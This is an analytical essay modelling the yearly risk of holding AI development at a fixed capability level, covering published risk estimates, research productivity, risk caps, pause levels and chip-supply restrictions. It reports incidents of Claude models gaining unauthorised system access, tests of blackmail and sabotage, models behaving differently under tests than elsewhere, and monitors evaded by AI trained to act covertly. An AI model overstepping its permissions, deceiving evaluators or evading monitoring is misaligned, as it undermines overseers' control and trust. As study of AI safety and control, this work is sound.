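The limit of w/m applies only to risks that safety research makes smaller. Alignment research does little about theft, since a thief can retrain a stolen model, or about an executive who seizes control of a company's systems. Let v be the yearly hazard from such sources. If w and m are now yearly rates too, the cumulative hazard over T years is

w(1 − e^(−mT))/m + vT.

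The term vT keeps growing for as long as the hold lasts. Suppose the misalignment hazard starts at 12 percent a year and halves every 2.9 months, while v, the hazard from theft and insiders, stays at 1 percent a year. Misalignment adds 3.9 percentage points of cumulative hazard in the first year and almost nothing after the second. Theft and insiders have added as much by the middle of the fifth year. After ten years they account for 10 of the 14 points, although the misalignment hazard started twelve times as high.

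The table shows how this changes the worked example. The total hazard starts at 5 percent a year, and research lowers both the transition risk and the reducible part of the hazard at a rate of 25 percent a year.

| Part of the 5% that research cannot reduce | Best wait | Success at best wait | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 82% | 79% | 81% |
| 1 point | 5.6 years | 78% | 78% | 76% |
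| 2.5 points | 3.5 years | 76% | 75% | 69% |
| All 5 points | 2.4 years | 74% | 71% | 59% |

A hazard of just 1 percent a year that alignment research cannot reduce is enough to shorten the best wait from unlimited to under six years. Better security can reduce this hazard, but that requires different work.

Some incidents involve both security and alignment failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents, which the company had reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were being tested without their usual hacking safeguards, and they reached the internet because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

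When harm requires both a security lapse and a badly behaved model, the two probabilities multiply. Suppose models get out of test environments ten times a year and do serious damage one time in ten. Halving either number halves the damage, so alignment research can reduce some of the hazard that looks like a security problem. Models can also misbehave without a security lapse. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

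### What experiments show about safety productivity

The closest thing to a measurement of m is how much a piece of research reduces misbehaviour in tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, by testing it in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the table, tokens are the fragments of text a model learns from.

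| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

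The advice did as well as the largest set of test-like examples while using one twenty-eighth as much text, but its quality mattered. The rate rose from 1 to 19 percent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

The last two methods each halved the rate in this test about four and a half times. But Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. A planner who treated the test rate as the hazard would have credited training on test-like situations with a large gain in safety that barely existed elsewhere. That training would also have made the remaining misalignment harder to detect. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but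 misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

The order of training can matter as much as the amount. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. We therefore can't work out how much protection a month of research provides just from the computing power or training data it used.

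Anthropic's researchers who study models' inner workings remain cautious. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So in a race, new models can undo some of the progress in monitoring. A hold would stop that, which is a reason to expect m to be higher during a hold than recent experience suggests.

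Neither source measures hazard. Getting a hazard rate from the test results would require multiplying how often a running system meets a serious temptation, how often it gives in, and how often that causes a catastrophe. Kutasov and colleagues measured only how often a model gives in, and only to temptations they had thought of. Lindsey gives a team's judgment of how alignment training tends to work, but no rate.

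AI agents could make safety research much faster, at least on problems that people can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten and beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents on the humans' ideas did not help.

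Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because a benchmark could show whether a solution worked. Without a benchmark, the people checking an AI researcher's work could miss its mistakes. Anthropic's announcement of the results, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Automation may therefore make m very high for known faults but leave it close to zero for the hidden faults that account for most of the danger late in a hold.

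The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had developed them on. This supports Gan's assumption that safety knowledge carries over to later models, but only for a modest increase in size. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) thought that most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. If that worry is justified, m will be higher for the systems that keep running than for the step to superintelligence, so continuing a hold could become safe long before ending it would be.

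During a hold, developers could measure the effect of safety research more directly by counting incidents per million ordinary tasks before and after each safety improvement. If incidents fell from 40 one year to 20 the next over the same amount of work, the probability of so large a fall by chance would be less than 1 percent. The yearly m for small incidents would then be roughly 0.7, though the rate for catastrophes might fall more slowly.

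## What yearly risk published plans and estimates imply

Planners may one day be able to estimate the yearly risk of a hold from incident counts. For now they have to rely on judgment, and hardly anyone has published a yearly figure. But several forecasters have estimated the total risk of a plan, which puts an upper limit on the yearly risk.

### From a total to a yearly rate

Kokotajlo's estimate of a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe assumes that governments carry out Plan A, or something like it. According to 80,000 Hours, the Plan A scenario puts the chance of that at only 5 to 20 percent.

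A probability of 15 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.163, which averages 1.6 percent a year over ten years. The average rate before the move to superintelligence should be lower, because the 15 percent also covers that move. However, the complete halt lasts only about half the decade. If all the risk fell within a five-year halt, the rate would be 3.3 percent a year.

Kokotajlo expects much of the risk to come earlier than that. He worries most that a national regulator will mistake a dangerous system for a safe one and approve it. He told 80,000 Hours that this could happen at any time but is most likely relatively early, before regulators and scientists have experience. He also suspects that much of the misalignment risk comes from new kinds of AI, and that making current kinds larger and running more of them is "only slightly more risky". Both opinions suggest a rate well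 below 3.3 percent for the halt itself.

Part of a plan's total risk may also come from developing AI up to the level at which developers mean to pause. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers the case where methods for controlling AI stop working before systems reach that level. Continuing development up to the pause would then probably carry a substantial risk of AI takeover along the way.

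The 15 percent is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's estimate, reported by Friedman, of a 48 percent chance that the deal will break down or suffer serious damage in its first decade. For both figures to hold, at most 31 percent of these failures could end in catastrophe, even if catastrophe had no other cause. But Kokotajlo thinks that AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, and that a broken deal would probably restart the race. If half of all full collapses led to catastrophe, the chance of a full collapse could be at most 30 percent. So either much of the 48 percent is damage short of collapse, or the two estimates are inconsistent.

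*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans that need different amounts of political support. An abstract of the post gives a 7 percent risk of AI takeover under Plan A, which has the most political support and allows ten years for safety work. The risk is 75 percent under Plan E, which has almost no safety effort. Seven percent over ten years averages 0.7 percent a year, again including the move to superintelligence. This figure covers only takeover by misaligned AI, not misuse of stolen AI or people using AI to seize power.

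The two estimates are not independent, because the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists both Greenblatt and Kokotajlo among the scenario's authors. Both have good forecasting records. Greenblatt was the second most accurate AI forecaster of 2025 among 413 entries, according to thezvi. But success with questions that resolve within a year is weak evidence of skill at estimating the risk of an untried ten-year plan.

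### How much of the total belongs to the hold

Binder's model offers one way to divide a published total risk between the hold and the move to superintelligence. If planners end the hold at the best moment, research lowers the transition risk at a rate of 25 percent a year, and nothing goes wrong before the hold begins, then only one hazard rate fits both the published total and the stopping condition, r = h/(h + k). Here r is the transition risk when the hold ends, h is the yearly hazard rate during the hold, and k is the rate at which research lowers the transition risk.

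| Estimate of total risk | Length of hold | Highest possible average rate per year | Rate per year in Binder's model | Transition risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 15% | 10 years | 1.6% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Kokotajlo, 15% | 5 years | 3.3% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| Greenblatt, 7% | 10 years | 0.7% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Greenblatt, 7% | 5 years | 1.5% | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Kokotajlo's ten-year figures imply a 54 percent risk from the transition if it happened at once, which fits his pessimism about a race. His five-year figures imply only 24 percent, which fits less well.

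Greenblatt's ten-year figures imply a starting risk of 25 percent, far below the 75 percent under Plan E. Starting from 75 percent, research would have to lower the transition risk at about 40 percent a year to bring the total down to 7 percent. The hazard rate of the hold would still be only about 0.6 percent a year, so that rate doesn't depend much on the starting risk.

If rates like these are right, a long hold is worthwhile. In the worked example above, with a starting risk of 30 percent, the best wait is about 7.5 years at a hazard of 1.2 percent a year and 11 years at 0.5 percent.

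*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that a well-run five-year slowdown could reduce takeover risk far more than a ten-year slowdown that stops at a low level of capability and makes no extra sacrifices for safety. The total risk for ten years therefore does not show the risk for five. The estimates describe particular plans carried out fairly well, so a government that held AI below dangerous capability for the same number of years but did little research could face a much higher total.

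Some well-known estimates cannot be converted into a yearly rate for a hold. In September 2026, Hubinger personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. Ten percent over ten years would be about 1.1 percent a year. But Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk, so most of the danger must come from future models, which a hold would keep developers from building. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) likewise describes that month's warnings from Anthropic researchers as warnings about rogue superintelligence.

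### A cap of one percent a month

*How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, does state a rate, giving less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month as an example of a limit. The AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk the ideal option, if governments could carry it out well. The simplest option in the proposal is a temporary pause. The proposal suggests how the United States could begin on its own to control the pace of automated AI development. It came out about a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, in late July 2026, asking the US government to help develop ways to do so.

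Several outside organisations, with the same access to each company's systems as an employee, would estimate that company's risk for a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would determine whether the company was within the limit. A company could stay within the limit by slowing down, choosing safer methods or withdrawing a model that misbehaved.

The 1 percent comes from the same two judgments that Gan used to fit his model, a 75 percent risk of takeover at full speed and about 40 percent with risk caps. The AI Futures Project estimates that regulation might reduce the risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. That risk is equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.95 percent per company per month when divided among three companies over the 18 months that development would take at full speed.

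The calculation holds only if development still takes 18 months, but the regulation is meant to slow it down. If development took 30 months, three companies each running a 1 percent risk a month would have a combined 59 percent chance of causing a takeover. Keeping the total at 40 percent would require capping each company at about 0.6 percent a month. The AI Futures Project also expects less risk in the early months, so it would set the limit above the average monthly risk. Gan's ceiling of about 1.6 percent is close to such a limit.

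The table treats the cap as a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a month and assumes that every company uses all of it.

| Time at the cap | One company | Three companies | Ten companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 30% | 70% |
| 18 months | 16% | 42% | 83% |
| 5 years | 45% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 10 years | 70% | 97% | Almost certain |

Such a cap may make sense during a short, dangerous period of development. A 75 percent risk over 18 months is 2.6 percent per company per month, so the cap would cut the rate by more than half, and the risk would end with the period. During a hold, the monthly risk continues until somebody decides to stop, so capping the monthly rate doesn't limit the total.

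An agreement lasting a decade would also remove the reason for accepting so much risk. The AI Futures Project bases its limit on what the United States could achieve alone, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. A government that expects a rival to overtake it within a year may have to accept risks that it could not justify under such an agreement.

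A long hold would therefore need a limit on total risk. To keep the risk from three companies to 5 percent over ten years, each would have to stay below 0.014 percent a month, about a seventieth of the proposed cap. The limit should also cover all companies together, because Plan A lets more companies reach the same level of capability. If each had a separate allowance, the permitted risk would grow every time another company caught up.

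Companies' actual risk could be lower than the cap. Under the proposal, a company that makes its systems safer can then advance their capability, so its risk may stay near the cap. During a hold it couldn't do this, so its risk might fall far below 1 percent a month.

The AI Futures Project calls its threshold of 1 percent a month "enormously high". US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours. One percent a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, for an event that could end civilisation. Yet the group thinks even 1 percent may be extremely difficult to achieve when AI is changing so fast.

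### What an uncertain rate does

The published figures range from less than 1 percent a year to 12 percent for one company at the cap, and the true rate could lie outside that range. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 10 percent a year, the chance of getting through ten years is 66 percent. That is higher than the 59 percent calculated from the average rate, as in the earlier example of an uncertain rate.

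Ten years without a catastrophe would raise the probability of the lower rate from 50 to 72 percent and reduce the expected rate for the eleventh year to about 3.1 percent. This inference fails if the yearly risk can rise later, as with a misaligned system that waits before acting, or if harm has already begun unnoticed, as after a secret theft of model weights.

Nobody would be alive to record an extinction, so survivors always find a clean record. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can infer about the risk from that record, but a planner deciding before the hold can ignore the dispute because the 66 percent figure does not depend on it.

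Knowing the rate beforehand would be very valuable. The table uses the worked example's starting risk of 30 percent and research that lowers this risk at a rate of 25 percent a year.

| What the planner knows | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is 0.5% | 10.9 years | 93% |
| The rate is 10% | 2 months | 70% |
| Only that the two are equally likely | 2.6 years | 74% |

Learning the rate before choosing how long to wait would raise a planner's average chance of success from 74 to 81 percent, without making any AI system safer. A planner who doesn't know the rate picks a wait that is far too short if the rate is low and too long if it is high.

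When estimates spread over several orders of magnitude, the average can differ greatly from the typical case. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that "means are misleading" for this reason, and concludes that the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. Suppose the hazard rate of a hold is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 percent a year. The ten-year risk is 1 percent or less in half of these cases, but the average is 18 percent, and the highest rate accounts for 86 percent of that average.

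A planner has to choose before knowing which possible world is the real one, so the average is the chance of catastrophe the planner faces. Bates is right, though, that it describes hardly any of those worlds. The example also suggests investigating the highest rate first, because ruling it out would reduce the ten-year risk from 18 to under 4 percent. Learning whether a low rate is 0.01 or 0.1 percent would barely change that risk.

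### How people arrive at these numbers

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the probabilities accompanying Plan A are only quick guesses from each author. His group can also draw on about a hundred role-playing exercises in which people act as presidents, company leaders and AI systems. Most began with a race, but about ten assumed that the United States and China had already agreed informally on something like Plan A, and these went much better on average.

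Misaligned AI still took over in roughly two exercises based on Plan A. In one, governments limited computing power but could not see what companies used it for. They kept cutting the limits, alignment research made little progress, and a new American administration then removed the restrictions. These exercises are not random samples of the future, because the person playing the AI systems decides whether those systems are misaligned. Even if they were random samples, two failures in ten would be compatible with a true failure rate between 3 and 56 percent. Exercises like these are better for finding ways a plan can fail than for estimating how often it would fail.

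Experts have disagreed for years about the overall risk, and discussion alone does not resolve this. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it, to study why they disagreed so strongly (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). They estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 from all AI systems, from present models to superintelligence.

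People who disagree about such a total can still agree about the risk of a hold. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A put the chance of extinction or loss of human control at 98 percent if AI research continued much as before. The same reader would let companies keep running widely used models, because those probably wouldn't contribute to a loss of control however people combined them. That implies a very high transition risk and a hazard rate near zero for today's models, but it doesn't settle the rate for the far more capable top-expert-dominating AI. A useful survey would therefore ask about the risk of a hold at a named level of capability, for a fixed number of years, separately from the risk of the transition that follows.

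Estimates can also differ because people have different events in mind. The AI Futures Project points out that a takeover would probably happen in many steps. An early step might be a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre, and a late one might be the deaths of more than a billion people. If two equally pessimistic assessors expect one in five cases of the early step to reach the late one, the assessor who counts the early step will give a rate five times as high as the one who counts only the late step. Regulators would have to choose a definition before comparing the estimates.

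Averaging assessors' estimates can also make the decision depend almost entirely on one person's judgment. Suppose four of five assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1 percent and the fifth puts it at 5 percent. The average is 1.08 percent, which exceeds the cap. If the fifth assessor lowers the estimate to 4.5 percent, the average falls to 0.98 percent and the company passes. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find that their AI is safe.

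### Measurements that could narrow the range

Checking these estimates by waiting for catastrophes would be too slow and too dangerous. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate above 1 percent a month with 95 percent confidence would take 300 company-months without a catastrophe. Three companies would need more than eight years to accumulate that many, and one of them might cause a catastrophe in that time.

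Regulators could test assessors on events that happen more often than catastrophes. Suppose one assessor expects each company to have two serious incidents a year, such as agents getting into systems without permission, and another expects six. For three companies, they would predict 6 and 18 incidents in the first year. If seven occurred, the evidence would favour the lower forecast by about 74 to 1, as long as companies found and reported every incident. Regulators could then give more weight to the assessor who had predicted better. Being right about incidents doesn't prove that someone is right about catastrophes, but persistent errors would be a good reason to distrust both kinds of estimate.

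Staged attacks could measure a different part of the risk, which is how often monitoring misses an attack. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in Plan A, several AI systems trained by different companies would monitor every AI at work. Other teams would train AI systems to do suspicious things without getting caught, and developers would strengthen the monitoring whenever an attack succeeded. If the monitors caught 300 out of 300 realistic attacks, they would probably miss fewer than 1 percent of similar ones. At that miss rate, if a held system made two serious attempts a year and one in ten undetected attempts led to catastrophe, the risk from this source would be below 0.2 percent a year. The test doesn't measure how often a system would try, or cover kinds of attack nobody has thought of. As with earlier safety tests, a system might also behave differently when the opportunity was real.

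These measurements need information that companies mostly keep to themselves. The AI Futures Project wants developers to share incident details, how they divide their computing power, and whether they trained their models to appear safer than they are. Many companies have begun to give METR such information for its risk report, but the report contains no quantitative estimate of risk. A regulator could ask for an estimate now, broken down by cause and covering a stated period. The early estimates would be poor, but people could compare them with what happened and learn which assessors to trust before a long hold depended on their judgment.

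## Whether to hold at a weaker level, stay, or move on

The stopping condition compares only waiting at the present level with moving to a higher one, so if assessors found that a hold carried a high yearly risk, it would seem to favour moving on to superintelligence soon. Developers can also run fewer systems, go back to a weaker model or shut everything down. Each of these lowers the yearly risk without starting the transition, but usually slows safety research.

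### A weak level and a strong level

In an invented example, the transition risk starts at 30 percent and governments can hold at either of two levels. At the weak level, the permitted systems carry a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, and research lowers the transition risk at a rate of 10 percent a year. At the strong level, the hazard is 5 percent a year, but research lowers the transition risk at a rate of 40 percent a year because more capable systems do more of the work. The table gives the best chance of success at each level.

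| Time available | Weak level | Strong level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 72% | 76% |
| 3 years | 77% | 79% |
| 5 years | 80% | 79% |
| 10 years | 85% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 87%, after 18.4 years | 79%, after 2.5 years |

The strong level is better with three years available, the two levels are equal at about 4.1 years, and the weak level is clearly better with unlimited time. The strong level's figure stops rising because waiting there longer than 2.5 years does more harm than good.

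The ratio of hazard (h) to research speed (k) explains this. Waiting should stop when the transition risk has fallen to h/(h + k), which depends only on that ratio. The ratio is 0.05 at the weak level and 0.125 at the strong one, so the final transition risks are 4.8 percent and 11 percent. Whether the risk can fall that far at a given level depends on the time available. Suppose governments switched off every advanced system, which cut the hazard to 0.1 percent a year and slowed research to 2 percent. The ratio would again be 0.05 and the best chance of success 87 percent, but reaching it would take 92 years.

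If lessons from the weak systems still apply to the strong ones, governments with about two to eight years do best by splitting that time between the two levels, but the gain is small. With three years, the best split is 1.2 years at the weak level and 1.8 at the strong one, which adds less than a percentage point.

### How much time there is

Nobody can promise a government that Plan A's deal will last 18 years. Friedman reports a 48 percent chance of failure or serious damage within ten years. Applied to the deal at a constant rate, that risk gives it an 85 percent chance of lasting 2.5 years intact, but only a 30 percent chance of lasting 18.4 years.

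Dangers that are equally likely each year at both levels, such as wars and pandemics, also count against the weak level, because people face them for longer. In the example, an extra hazard of 1 percentage point a year cancels the weak level's advantage, leaving both levels with a 77 percent chance of success. With any larger extra hazard, the strong level is better.

The possible collapse of an agreement can easily do more harm than that. In an earlier example, a 5 percent yearly chance of collapse added 2.5 percentage points of risk a year. Adding 2.5 points to both hazards gives a 75 percent chance of success at the strong level and 71 percent at the weak one. This probably overstates the risk at the weak level, since developers starting from weaker systems would need longer to reach superintelligence, giving governments more time to react. According to thezvi, Raymond Arnold also thinks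 it is important to ask how long a deal would last when choosing between Plan A and a full shutdown.

### Running fewer systems, or stepping back

Running fewer systems usually reduces risk but also slows research. Suppose the hazard at the strong level is proportional to the number of systems, while research speed grows only with the square root of that number. Halving the number then raises the best chance of success from 79 to 82 percent but lengthens the wait from 2.5 to 4.6 years. The gain disappears if 2 of the 5 points of hazard come from dangers such as theft, which depend little on how many copies are running.

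Which systems developers switch off matters more. If the copies that serve customers cause half the hazard and contribute nothing to research, withdrawing them raises the chance of success to 85 percent after 4.1 years. However, thezvi reports that the AI Futures Project wants people to receive some benefit from AI during the slowdown, partly to keep the agreement stable. Customers who lost their services might press their governments to leave the agreement.

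Developers can also return to a weaker model. Suppose they reach the strong level and immediately find that its hazard is 10 percent a year rather than 5. If they stay there, their chance of success is at best 72 percent, after one year. If they go back to the weak level, it is 77 percent with three years available and 87 percent with unlimited time. The high hazard is a good reason to leave the strong level, but returning to the weak level is better than moving on.

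Returning to a weaker model does not remove all the risk created by building a stronger one. A thief can still steal the stronger model's weights from storage, and other developers may know how to train a similar model. Deleting the weights removes the risk of theft but also destroys the system that researchers wanted to study, though they keep what they have already learned from it.

### The case for stopping late

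Holding at a strong level makes most sense when time is short. The alignment roadmap for *AI 2040*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, is written for a case where a responsible company leads its competitors by only 1 to 12 months. It recommends that, by default, the company keep raising capability until its AI systems can take over AI development from people, including nearly all the safety research. The company would pause there and spend most of its lead making the systems trustworthy, but save some so that the systems would not have to rush after the handover.

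If a company pauses later, more capable systems do the safety work, and researchers can study systems closer to the ones they fear. This argument only works if reaching that level is much less dangerous than going past it. Greenblatt and Larsen would usually accept some risk of losing control on the way, in return for more time to make the handover safe. In the example above, a company with one year would also do better at the strong level, with a 76 percent chance of success rather than 72 percent. But a short lead limits what any plan can achieve. Greenblatt and Larsen think takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their advice.

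A company with a large lead should pause earlier, in their view, because it can stop on the way up and still have enough time at the handover level. They would also slow down early if security was bad and Chinese developers depended mainly on leaked American models and algorithms. An American slowdown would then slow China too, so the lead would barely shrink. In both cases the company has more time than usual, and the comparison of levels also favours a weaker level when there is more time.

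Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* favors reaching AGI quickly and then pausing, which gives some support to a late stop. But part of his reason for hurrying is that people are dying of other causes in the meantime.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's work suggests stopping near human level but not beyond it. He uses "safety tax" to mean how much developers have to invest to stay safe at each level of capability, and he expects it to be low for systems about as smart as people. Such a system would find it hard to build up its own power or run a secret laboratory, and companies could watch for one that tried to steer them from inside.

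Cotton-Barratt thinks the tax peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Researchers can measure progress in capability more easily than progress in safety, so AI may automate capability research first. He expects the tax to fall for much stronger systems, because earlier systems will by then have worked out a good deal about how to align them. He is not very confident in this picture. If he is right, overshooting a hold at the level of top human experts by even a little could raise the tax substantially. Developers who left such a hold would also enter the range where the tax is highest, so they could infer little about the risk of the next step from a low hazard during the hold.

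Large numbers of human-level systems may be much more dangerous than one. Commenting on thezvi's post, Mitchell Porter doubted that millions of expert-level systems could run for years without producing superintelligence. A member of the Plan A team replied that legal AI research would be regulated and completely transparent, and that an illegal project would struggle to stay hidden. Porter answered that people would lose control whatever the rules, and compared the systems to copies of the mathematician John von Neumann: "A million digital von Neumanns is an apocalyptic event". The team's reply covers people who break the rules, but only partly addresses the risk that the AI systems themselves would break them.

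A late pause may also be harder to arrange. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) argues that governments and companies would find it harder to stop because human-level AI would be so valuable. But governments may have seen much clearer evidence of danger by then, which could make them willing to pause for longer.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* strongly favours automated alignment research, but points out that the time available matters even if AI systems do nearly all of the work.

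### MIRI's proposed halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants to stop much earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a halt before AI can automate AI research. People could keep using existing models, so this is a hold at a weak level. The agreement would limit the number of calculations developers could use to train new models.

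| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much compute as the upper limit allows. Under these rules people could keep running it, but nobody could train another model on that scale or keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

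The halt would also ban research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold every year. Over twenty years that would be a 3.5 billion-fold fall, and limits on large data centres would become useless long before then. If the ban slowed the trend to a tenth of its rate, the fall over the same period would be ninefold. A halt lasting decades therefore depends at least as much on restricting research as on tracking chips.

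Scher and colleagues want to stop early because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once developers have trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments have to police its use as well as the training of new models. They also doubt that AI can solve alignment quickly. Early human-level systems may not be capable enough, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also have to trust such a system or find a way to get useful work from one they didn't trust.

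They do not set an end date. Conditions for lifting the restrictions might include years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but want governments to prepare for a much longer one in case the problem proves hard.

But weaker systems may be unable to do the research. In the example, if research at the weak level lowered the transition risk by less than 4 percent a year, the strong level would be better no matter how long governments could wait. One critic of a shutdown argued similarly, in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, that a deal achieves much less if nobody uses advanced AI for useful work during it.

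The hazard at the strong level matters just as much. If it were below 2 percent a year instead of 5, the strong level would be better for a hold of any length. Dividing Kokotajlo's published total into yearly rates gave 1.2 to 1.8 percent, so someone who accepts his figures has good reason to stop late. MIRI's researchers expect much more danger from systems at that level, and if they are right, the weak level is better, provided the halt lasts. Much of the dispute therefore depends on two numbers that nobody has measured.

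### Restricting or dismantling the chip supply

MIRI's halt would leave existing chips in place, partly so people can keep using current models and partly to make the agreement politically possible. A country that broke the agreement could therefore start training quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments had also dismantled the chips and the factories that make them.

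Other proposals go further. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a Lightcone staff member who had worked on the scenario suggested letting algorithms improve but heavily restricting the supply of chips, and thought this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another commenter proposed destroying many existing chips, the factories and the most advanced chip-making machines, and splitting up the teams that know how to build them. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding the supply chain and training leading models again would take an estimated 10 to 20 years, giving governments time to make a new agreement. Such a plan largely avoids the build-up of chips that makes a late collapse of Plan A so dangerous.

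Dismantling the AI chip supply chain is more practical than it sounds because few companies are involved. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Governments could buy out the companies and pay people to hand in chips. The plan becomes less effective with delay, because chip-making knowledge spreads and the models that anyone can download become more capable, so a few leftover chips could do more harm.

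In the example, 15 years at the weak level would give an 87 percent chance of success if research kept its speed, but research that relies on large experiments would slow down with fewer chips. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the theoretical alignment work most worth doing needs very little computing power and won't need more for decades. If that is right, restricting chips would slow capability far more than safety. But researchers who learn by testing models would still lose much of what they work with.

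Many people also worry about surveillance. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, answers readers who compared Plan A's chip tracking to a "global panopticon". The tracking is meant to let America and China each know where all the chips are, so that neither has to trust the other. With an exemption like MIRI's for small numbers of chips, ordinary computer owners would not notice it. The worry grows if algorithms improve until ordinary computers are enough for dangerous AI, which is another reason MIRI wants to restrict research.

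### Covert projects

A secret project would matter more if everyone else had given up their chips. Kokotajlo thinks dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but illustrates this risk with a project that has 100,000 hidden chips. Under Plan A, its owner would gain little because other developers would have far more chips. After dismantling, the same project might be the most advanced in the world by 2040 and only a few years from automating AI research.

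The commenter who proposed dismantling gave several replies:

- Spies would probably find such a project, with a chance of more than 70 percent, and governments that had just destroyed their own factories would probably bomb it.
- Its chips might wear out in about five years, and it couldn't easily replace them.
- A secret superintelligence would find few robots and data centres to take over, whereas under Plan A it would find a great many.

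These are reasonable guesses, but the first assumes that both governments are too afraid of AI to cheat. Another reader objected that each side could gain power by secretly going a little further than the other, wherever they set the limit. Greater fear might only lead them to agree on a lower limit and then break it.

In comments on thezvi's post, the Plan A team estimates a chance of around 10 percent that a covert project reaches top-expert-dominating AI undetected before 2040. The project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading laboratories had before the deal. Spread over ten years, the risk is about 1 percent a year. If one such success in three led to a catastrophe, covert projects would add about 0.35 percentage points of hazard a year, a third of what would cancel the weak level's advantage. Nobody has published a similar estimate for a world without a chip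 industry.

### Letting evidence decide

Since the best level depends on rates that nobody knows yet, governments should not fix the date or the level too firmly in advance. Bostrom's testing model shows how a rule that reacts to evidence could work. Each test fails with a probability equal to the system's true risk of catastrophe. The model includes seven possible risks, which average 50 percent before any test. Ignoring any research between tests, one pass lowers the estimate to 20 percent and a second lowers it to 12. A failure on the first test raises it to 80. Such tests can identify a terrible system, but Bostrom notes that they usually can't tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

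In his model, developers respond to a test by launching or waiting. In a hold, they could also step back to a weaker level. Suppose governments have ten years, and the hazard at the strong level is equally likely to be 1 or 9 percent a year. After a year of operation at that level, they learn which it is.

| Plan | Success if the hazard is 1% | If it is 9% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the weak level for ten years | 85% | 85% | 85% |
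| Use the strong level and leave on a fixed date, after 2.7 years | 87% | 70% | 79% |
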